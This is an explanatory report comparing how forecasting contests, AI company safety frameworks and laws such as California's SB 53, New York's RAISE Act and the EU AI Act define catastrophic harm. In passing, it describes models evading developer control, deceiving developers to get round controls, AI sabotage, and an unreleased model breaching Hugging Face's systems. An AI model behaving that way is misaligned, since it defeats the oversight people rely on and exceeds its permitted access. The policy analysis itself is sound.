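# How surveys, prediction markets, AI safety frameworks and laws define catastrophic harm, and how to compare them

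## What a catastrophe threshold is and who uses one

A catastrophe threshold is the level above which a document classifies harm as catastrophic, severe or critical. Forecasters, AI developers, legislators and the people who test AI models all set such thresholds, but at very different levels. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people is large enough to be catastrophic. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest on threats to humanity, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of all humans within five years. With a little over 8 billion people alive, that means some 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the Californian figure. The difference in deaths may be even larger, because California's figure can include people who survive.

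### What each user needs the line for

The gap exists partly because the definitions serve different purposes. A forecaster needs to know afterwards whether the event happened, so forecasting questions carry resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether it did. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 near-term questions from its tournament, all resolved by mid-2025, and found that subject experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with a proven record) had done about equally well. It could not have made that comparison with questions about something as vague as "serious harm". The questions about catastrophe itself have decades to run, so whoever judges them may have little except the text to rely on. One of them, reproduced in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*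 (2023), is worded so that a judge has fairly little to decide. It concerns the chance that an engineered pathogen will, within a five-year period, kill more than 1% of the humans alive at the start of that period.

AI developers use a catastrophe threshold in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting the worst risks of a company's most capable models. The threshold defines the harms the policy is meant to prevent, which helps developers decide when a model needs more safeguards. They have to act before any harm occurs, so a threshold's being easy to apply in hindsight doesn't help them.

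Legislators attach duties to a catastrophe threshold. California's law requires large developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk, publish summaries of the results and report certain incidents to the state. No state office could enforce a reporting duty that began only after 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, so a legislature has good reason to set its threshold low enough to cover events that might plausibly happen while the law is in force.

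Evaluators have the hardest job applying a threshold, because they can't stage the harm it describes. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm. Evaluators need a threat model, which describes a path from the model's ability to the harm, through an actor or the model itself. They then test some step along that path. They often measure uplift, the extra chance of success that the model gives an actor over a stated baseline. Evaluators use the threshold to decide which paths to test. For example, a path that could lead to 60 deaths would count under the Californian threshold but not under the tournament's.

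### Taking a definition apart

The number of deaths is the part of a definition that people remember, but it is one element of nine. An invented definition shows what the others do:

> A catastrophe is a single incident in which an AI system directly causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within one year.

Consider four equally invented events.

- **Blackout:** an AI system that runs a regional power grid shuts it down in a heatwave; 300 people die and the damage comes to $40 billion.
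- **Pathogen:** a terrorist group follows a model's advice to make and release a virus, which kills 20,000 people in four months.
- **Chatbot:** wrong medical advice from a chatbot kills 5,000 people in a year, in separate households.
- **Leak:** an AI controller at a chemical plant lets solvent into the groundwater; 200 people die in the first year and 2,000 more over the next two decades, with modest damage to property.

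Only the blackout is a catastrophe under the definition as it stands. The pathogen kills far more people but doesn't count, because the group released it, not the AI system. The table changes one element at a time.

| Element | What to ask | In the invented definition | One change and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Deaths, injuries, money, something else? | Deaths and damage | Leave out damage: the blackout no longer counts |
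| Size | How much of it? | 1,000 deaths; $10 billion | Lower the deaths to 100: the leak counts |
| "Or" versus "and" | Is one unit enough, or must the harm pass the line in every unit? | "Or" | Put "and": the blackout, with 300 deaths, no longer counts |
| Time window | Over what period does the harm add up? | One year | Allow 25 years: the leak counts |
| Single-incident rule | Must the harm come from one event? | Yes | Drop the rule: the chatbot deaths count |
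| Causal standard | How closely must AI be tied to the harm? | "Directly causes" | Put "materially contributes to": the pathogen counts |
| Baseline | Harm compared with what? | Not stated | Add "that would not otherwise have occurred": the blackout drops out if the old software would have failed in the same heat |
| Irreversibility | Must the harm be one that nobody can undo or recover from? | No | Require it of the region as a whole: the blackout drops out once power and services return |
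| Probability and horizon | How likely must the harm be, and by when? | Not stated | Add "a chance above 1 in 10,000 within five years": the line now sorts AI systems by their risk, where before it sorted events |

Real definitions vary in all of these respects. The "and" in the third row is rare, but the literature on asteroid impacts has an example. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) called an impact a global catastrophe if it led to the deaths of more than a quarter of humanity; elsewhere Chapman and Morrison had also required that it destroy food crops. The definition with both conditions is narrower on paper, but the two probably cover nearly the same impacts, because an impact would kill that many people mainly through starvation after crop failure. An "and" matters when one harm can occur without the other, as can easily happen with deaths and financial losses.

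"Baseline" can refer to two separate comparisons. In the pathogen question above, the baseline is a population, the humans alive when the five years begin, so births during the period cannot offset the deaths. In Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023 and since superseded, the baseline was the world without the model. It referred to devastation "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it", which set both a causal standard and a baseline. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that this wording misses harm in which AI is one contributing cause among several, such as an arms race over AI that ends in conflict, and harm from several models that each stay below the threshold but together exceed it. The wording does miss these harms, but, as Kasirzadeh partly concedes, the longer the causal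 chain, the harder it is to predict the harm or trace it to a particular model.

Drafters can change several parts of a threshold while public attention stays on one. An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a threshold of more than 100 casualties, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". By the time of a later Assembly analysis, drafters had halved the casualty figure to 50 and changed the economic harm to damage to or loss of property.

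### Severity and probability

Severity is the size of a harm, measured in deaths, injuries, money or another unit, regardless of how likely the harm is. The usual formula for risk multiplies severity by probability. Baum (2009), in a review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, concluded from this that even an improbable global catastrophe may be a substantial risk. A catastrophe threshold normally sets only the severity, and a document that uses one may or may not include the probability of an event that severe.

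Documents use "severity" in different senses. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), the volume that Baum was reviewing, describes a risk's severity by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. Severity as used here is close to scope and intensity combined, and excludes probability. Comparing "severe risks" across documents requires checking which sense each one uses.

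A probability estimate means little without a stated severity. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a median 1% chance of human extinction by the same date, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The same people gave both numbers at the same time, and either could answer the question "how likely is disaster?" *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* warns that some studies estimate the chance of extinction, others the chance of some lesser collapse, and others never specify how bad the event would be.

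The clearest way to state both quantities is as an exceedance probability, the probability that harm reaches at least a given size within a given period. For example, Morrison and colleagues put the average interval between globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at about half a million years, or roughly a 0.02% chance per century of an impact that kills a quarter of humanity or more. Because this estimate includes a size, a period and a probability, readers can compare it with other estimates of the same form.

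Some documents also set a risk acceptance criterion, which is a limit on how probable a harm of a given severity may be before the activity must stop or change. The Californian definition has a similar but non-numerical test. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harm, with no figure for either "foreseeable" or "material".

### Harm thresholds and capability thresholds

A catastrophe threshold is the level of harm, measured in deaths or dollars, at which an event counts as a catastrophe. Frontier safety frameworks also contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework calls for more safeguards. The two are easy to confuse because companies use both to talk about catastrophic risk.

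The asteroid researchers faced a similar problem, because nobody can count an impact's victims in advance. Astronomers can estimate the energy of an approaching object, however, so Morrison and colleagues worked backwards from a threshold in deaths to one in energy. Deaths on that scale would come from mass starvation, which would follow if surface temperatures fell by a few degrees for many months. That cooling would take a certain quantity of fine dust in the stratosphere, and an impact would have to release about 500,000 megatons of energy to put it there. They thought this figure was uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction, and they cautioned that crossing a threshold need not mean a sharp change in the scale of danger.

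A capability threshold also stands in for harm, but the reasoning that connects the two is much weaker. Kasirzadeh describes Anthropic's 2023 framework as a measurement model in which catastrophic risk can't be observed, so the company inferred a safety level from observable signs: test results, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model) and the conditions of deployment. No equivalent of the physics of dust connects these signs to the risk. Kasirzadeh also found no rigorous justification for the numbers in the harm definition, "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars", and worried that a company could argue for a higher death toll in order to place its model at a lower level. That might not have worked, because by Kasirzadeh's own account a model reached the third safety level through substantial chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear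 risks or through low-level abilities to replicate autonomously, and neither condition mentions a number of deaths. Perhaps more troubling, the harm number could have changed a great deal without affecting anything the company did.

California's SB 53 uses both a harm threshold and capability thresholds. The legislature set the harm threshold in the law and left each large developer to define the capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" (AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

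### Earlier numbers for a global catastrophe

The best-known attempt to quantify catastrophe predates the current concern with AI and sets no exact threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They would count an event that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic loss, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed, but not one that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. Between these points, which are a factor of a thousand apart, "the definition is vague", and they saw no need for a precise cut-off at that stage. Both points imply that one death is equivalent to $1 million in losses, though the editors do not argue for that ratio.

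Later writers have tended to treat the upper point as a minimum. Baum's review, for example, defines global catastrophes as events that cause "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more". A death toll of one million might or might not qualify under the original wording, but it falls below Baum's minimum.

Other definitions use a share of the population. The asteroid researchers' quarter of humanity would be about 2 billion people today. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues set a lower share in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (2016). As ScienceAlert quotes it, their definition covers events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact", a phrase that makes the threshold much less precise. More recently, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) used an absolute number, several million fatalities,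 with the open-ended alternative of severe disruption to the global social and political order.

The choice between these thresholds determines how many past events a forecaster can draw on. Bostrom and Cirkovic write that global catastrophes have happened many times, even if one counts only disasters with more than 10 million deaths. Their partial list includes the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of the Great Leap Forward, both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Most of these events don't qualify if the threshold is a tenth of humanity. The 1918 influenza, for example, killed at most about one person in twenty, according to figures in a HuffPost article on the 2016 report. The Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian do qualify, since each may have killed closer to one in six. A forecaster using the lower threshold can therefore start from a base rate, the frequency of such events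 in the past. The higher threshold leaves only a couple of ancient and medieval plagues, so the forecaster must rely on argument for the rest of the estimate.

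## What the laws count as catastrophic

None of these older definitions has legal force. The laws on catastrophic harm from AI cover much smaller events. Other drafters have most often copied the definition in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York adopted the definition in December 2025, and the main bill before the US Congress uses the same numbers. The European Union instead regulates "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths.

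### California's definition, clause by clause

In SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is something that could happen, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is "foreseeable and material". Developers must also report any "critical safety incident", a separate term for events that includes harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. Read literally, this wording leaves out 60 deaths that nobody could have foreseen, because they would not have resulted from a foreseeable risk.

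The causal standard is fairly loose. A developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be the only cause or even the main one. "Storage" matters because thieves might steal a model that its developer never released. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations, so the definition excludes a smaller model even if it helped to kill thousands of people. In the findings in AGORA's copy of the law, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that California may then need another law.

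The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so 51 serious injuries would be enough even if no one died. The statute doesn't define "serious injury". Property can be "tangible or intangible", which presumably includes destroyed data and stolen cryptocurrency, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count.

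All of this harm must come from a single incident. There is no time window, so deaths from one release of a virus could probably be counted together even if they occurred over years. There is also no definition of "incident", which could matter a great deal in fraud cases. If a model stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a summer, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 600.

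During that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

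*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, gives a reason for this list. An expert group convened by Newsom had advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that each item on the list would once have required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can put that information together and guide the person through making one. The argument is stronger for weapons and hacking than for murder and theft, which people have always been able to commit without expertise.

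The same thinking explains the most important exclusion. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the public can already find, in "a substantially similar form", somewhere other than in the output of a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. The baseline is a world without any foundation models, whereas Anthropic's 2023 framework compared the world with and without one particular model. A lawyer could also argue that a clear set of instructions isn't "substantially similar" in form to the same facts scattered over forty scientific papers.

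The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so deaths in a lawful American military operation would not count. This exemption doesn't extend to state or foreign governments. A further exclusion covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main clause already requires a material contribution.

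### What falls outside it

The four invented events from the previous section show how much the list of conduct matters, assuming a frontier model was involved in each.

The blackout caused 300 deaths and $40 billion in damage, far above both figures, but it probably isn't a catastrophe under SB 53. A system that wrongly shuts down a power grid hasn't launched a cyberattack, and a human operator who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence but hardly of murder or assault. The blackout would count only if the system had evaded its operator's control. The leak at the chemical plant is excluded for the same reason. The chatbot deaths don't count either, because they happened in separate incidents and because bad medical advice isn't on the list. The pathogen counts if the model gave expert-level help that public sources didn't offer in similar form. The invented definition gave the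 opposite result for both the blackout and the pathogen.

SB 53's definition of catastrophe therefore covers weapons, crimes and loss of control, but excludes most accidents, even very large ones.

More surprisingly, the definition omits cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, though a hacker who attacks a hospital network this way may kill hundreds of people. It covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the clause on expert assistance doesn't mention cyberweapons. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, an earlier draft's list included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It also included any serious or violent felony that a model might commit with limited human intervention, a category that in California includes arson and kidnapping.

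Business losses are harder to classify. If a model's attack stops a payment network for a week, shops may lose billions in sales without losing any property they already owned. The July draft counted damage to "rights in money or property", which arguably covered more of these losses than the final wording does. Some might still count as losses of intangible property, such as rights under a contract, but lost sales alone probably would not.

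The committee's account of the dangers of frontier models also includes mass propaganda, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. These harms could not easily meet the definition, which requires a single incident and more than 50 casualties.

The reporting duty has a lower threshold, so some smaller events still have legal consequences. A developer must report loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), if either causes a single death or bodily injury. Even if no one has been hurt, it must also report a model that deceives it to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

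### How the number moved

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which used the term "critical harm". Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, took SB 1047 through the legislature in 2024. The table shows the definition from that bill onward.

| Text | People | Money | Must it be one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million in damage | No; a series of cyberattacks could count |
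| New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it, June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | No |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | One incident |
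| RAISE Act as amended, signed December 2025 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

SB 1047 also had an open-ended clause for other grave harms of comparable severity, which SB 53 lacks. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In the passages that the committee quotes, he objected to the bill's choice of models, not to its definition of harm. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 nevertheless kept a threshold based on computing power.

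The duties and penalties changed more between SB 1047 and SB 53 than the definition did. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties for a first offence of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and not to mislead anyone about it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The dollar threshold in the definition doubled while the duties shrank, so the threshold is a poor guide to how strict a law is.

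Legislators seem to have left no public explanation for any of the figures. The July analysis comes closest, saying that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations", but that reasoning would justify 1,000 casualties as well as 100. By September the committee had removed the remark, and its discussion of the definition gives no reason for the new figure. The September analysis does list ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Among other things, drafters had dropped independent audits, raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The list omits the halving of the number of casualties, which widened the definition. This is only a guess, but the halving may have been part of a trade, since drafters also removed "scheme, or course of conduct", which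 made the threshold harder to reach.

In New York, the biggest change was to the causal standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, along with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The earlier text, published by the New York State Senate, used "critical harm" throughout, even in its test for which safety incidents developers had to report. It also made harm difficult to attribute to a developer when another person had acted in between. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm and the harm a "probable consequence" of its activities. In the invented pathogen example, the terrorists' attack might have been foreseeable without being a probable result of releasing a chatbot, so the developer could have argued that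 the deaths were not a critical harm. The amended law requires only a material contribution.

Gluck finds that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically, and the New York State Senate's text of the amendments includes a section on loss of equity. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

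California's $1 billion threshold is likely to stay unchanged for some time. Every year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the statute doesn't require it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". The threshold also doesn't rise with inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms.

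### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses two terms with similar scope. One is "systemic risk", which is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the products and services that other companies build on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

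The European threshold applies to the model rather than the harm. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities in question if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Regulators can also consider other signs, including how many businesses use the model, and its reach is presumed significant if it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A Californian regulator starts with a large model and asks whether it might contribute to more than 50 casualties, while the European system can regulate a model because of its size or reach, without anyone first specifying a disaster it might cause.

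The Act's other term, "serious incident", has a low threshold. It covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. All four invented events would qualify. An AI system that unlawfully rejected job applicants because of their ethnicity might also qualify, even though nobody would be physically hurt.

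The EU's one-death threshold is for reporting a serious incident, so it is closer to California's threshold for a critical safety incident, which can also be one death or injury, than to California's 50-casualty threshold for catastrophe. The two reporting rules differ in how the harm must come about. California's covers a single death if it results from loss of control or stolen model weights, whereas the EU's covers almost any route to the harm.

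A Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes "systemic risk" more specific. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three overlap heavily with California's list, so a company operating in both places will probably study many of the same scenarios for each. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

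Because the EU sets no numerical threshold for harm, two companies can both assess systemic risk from cyberattacks while one worries about a ruined business and the other about a collapsed power grid. The code asks each signatory to set its own risk tiers and say which risks it will accept. This gives regulators something to check, but not a common threshold. However, the EU can take account of harm that builds up across millions of users, which California's rule excludes because it counts only single incidents.

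### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law with a comparable definition. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced in the House and referred to committee on 23 July. Progress on AI legislation has been slow. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

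The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies SB 53's 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and its single-incident and material-contribution requirements almost word for word, but its list of conduct differs. The weapons clause adds "cyber" weapons, which closes much of the gap for hackers who get help from a model. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". A model that supplied one simple but secret detail might therefore meet this test but not California's.

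The bill also defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. Any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would count, even if no one was hurt. SB 53's July draft treated stolen weights in much the same way, but California's drafters later limited the category to thefts that cause death or injury.

The bill's most original part is a test of how much risk is acceptable. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. This is a risk acceptance criterion without a numerical threshold. Under California's SB 53, a risk of 60 deaths and an equally probable risk of 60 million are both "catastrophic", but the second would need far larger benefits to pass the federal test. The federal definition includes no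 method for weighing benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is "present or impending". In such an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. The bill would also override state laws on the same subject, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a related Illinois law, SB 315. Because the bill's casualty and damage figures match those in the California and New York laws, the definition in those states would change mainly through the new list of conduct.

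Anthropic has drafted its own bill for lawmakers to consider, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The draft has no legal standing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls. As reported, this list is shorter than California's because it omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft.

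Press accounts and official summaries can leave out or change details that determine whether an event counts as catastrophic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes the same threshold as "killing or injuring more than 50 people". Omitting "seriously" before "injuring" would make the threshold cover many ordinary accidents. Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, although the bill requires more than 50. The Californian committee's synopsis of SB 53 leaves out injuries.

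The dispute over Anthropic's draft has had little to do with its numerical threshold for catastrophic harm. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the possible harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026)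 reports that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism, and that its head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough".

The word "imminent" could also matter more than the figure of 50, because without an imminent risk the government could not use the blocking power in Anthropic's draft, however many people might die. A model that makes a biological attack somewhat more likely over the next five years poses a foreseeable risk, which its developer should assess and disclose under SB 53, but it is much less clear that the risk is imminent.

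Six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which is neither a law nor a bill. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls without knowing how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but someone has to decide which harms the controls should prevent. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies will probably make much of that decision themselves.

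## What company safety frameworks count as catastrophic

Well before the accord, most of the large AI developers had decided in their frontier safety frameworks which harms their controls should prevent. The harms they chose differ widely, and some companies have more than one definition. Companies also revise their frameworks often, so a quotation from one is of little use without a version number and a date.

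### Anthropic: from a number to a "plain meaning"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's threshold for catastrophic harm was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026.

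Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) defines catastrophic risk without a figure for deaths or money. In a footnote, Anthropic says the term refers generally to "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as "existential threats" and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It adds that it uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition", and that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

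The new definition is wider than the old one because it no longer requires a model to cause the harm directly. It can therefore cover disasters in which AI is one of several causes, which Kasirzadeh had criticised the 2023 wording for missing. It is also narrower, since an attack that killed 5,000 people would have met the old figure but would hardly threaten humanity's existence or destabilise global systems. Those harms are only examples, so someone could argue that the attack still qualifies, though "most severe" suggests otherwise. "Plain meaning" is also a slightly odd description, because in ordinary English a dam failure can be a catastrophe, and few people reserve the word for threats to civilisation.

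Anthropic's policy is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons. It sets a capability threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop such weapons, with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". The pandemic killed about 7 million people by official counts, and estimates based on excess deaths are much higher. The official count is over a thousand times the lower end of "thousands", although "consequences" might also include economic losses and closed schools. For help with known weapons, the policy refers to "catastrophic damages" without specifying their size.

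Two further thresholds concern harms that are hard to count. One is sabotage by AI systems that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The other is automated research, which Anthropic fears could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power.

Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In its announcement, Anthropic called the Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary statement of what best practice should be, even when that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". The words "otherwise differs" allow the voluntary policy to omit some harms that the law covers.

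### OpenAI: two numbers

The test version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, gave a figure for economic damage but referred only to death or severe harm for "many" people. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

This definition is close to Anthropic's 2023 threshold, but it includes grave injuries and doesn't require a model to cause the harm directly. "Economic damage" is broader than the property damage in SB 53 because it includes lost sales. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident or occur within a set period.

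OpenAI says it set "a high bar" so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that other safety measures deal with smaller harms. That is a reason to choose a high number, but it doesn't explain why the number should be thousands of deaths rather than tens of thousands.

Severity is only one of five tests that a risk must pass before OpenAI gives an area of capability its closest attention:

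- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can test for abilities that closely track the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the threshold above.
- **Net new:** the outcome would not be possible at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with earlier tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

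The fourth test sets the baseline, and it is fairly easy to pass. If a model lets an amateur make a weapon for a few thousand dollars, the outcome is net new, even though a government laboratory might have been able to make the same weapon in 2021. OpenAI uses the five tests to decide what to track. It currently tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a much lower threshold. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including any material contribution by a model to a single incident with "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU's Code of Practice requires. In it, OpenAI uses the term "systemic risk" for both California's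 catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

OpenAI's wording is close to California's but omits serious injuries, which SB 53 counts along with deaths. A gas attack that killed ten people and left 200 with lasting lung damage would therefore meet the law's threshold but not the one in OpenAI's sentence. The omission may have no legal effect, because OpenAI's definition "includes" risks of this size without being limited to them, and the company commits elsewhere in the document to managing catastrophic risks as the Californian law defines them. But an employee who relied on that sentence alone could apply the wrong test.

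Combining the two laws also produces some strange results. For example, one of the framework's four categories is harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but the number of deaths is a poor measure of how bad a stolen election would be. OpenAI describes its approach to that category as exploratory.

OpenAI acknowledges in the newer document that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". In its announcement of 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

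The two harm thresholds differ by a factor of at least 40 in people and about 200 in money, but some of the capability thresholds beneath them are almost identical. Both documents describe a model that gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. If the same test result puts a model over both capability thresholds, the choice between 50 deaths and several thousand may not affect how OpenAI treats that model.

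Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after two developments. An unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, had shown signs of reaching a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security, including a two-week pause in one kind of training, but proposes no change to the definition of severe harm. It also mentions no deaths or large financial losses from the breach, so OpenAI seems to have changed its practices because of an event well below its threshold for severe harm.

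### Google: two levels without a boundary

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets separate capability thresholds for "severe" and "significant" harm. A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" if it could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.1 added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for models that could cause harm that is "significant but not severe".

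The same version introduced a glossary, but it has no entry for "significant" or "severe". Its entry for the lower level repeats that the harm is significant but not severe, which leaves the boundary between the two unclear. The framework has no figure for deaths, injuries or money.

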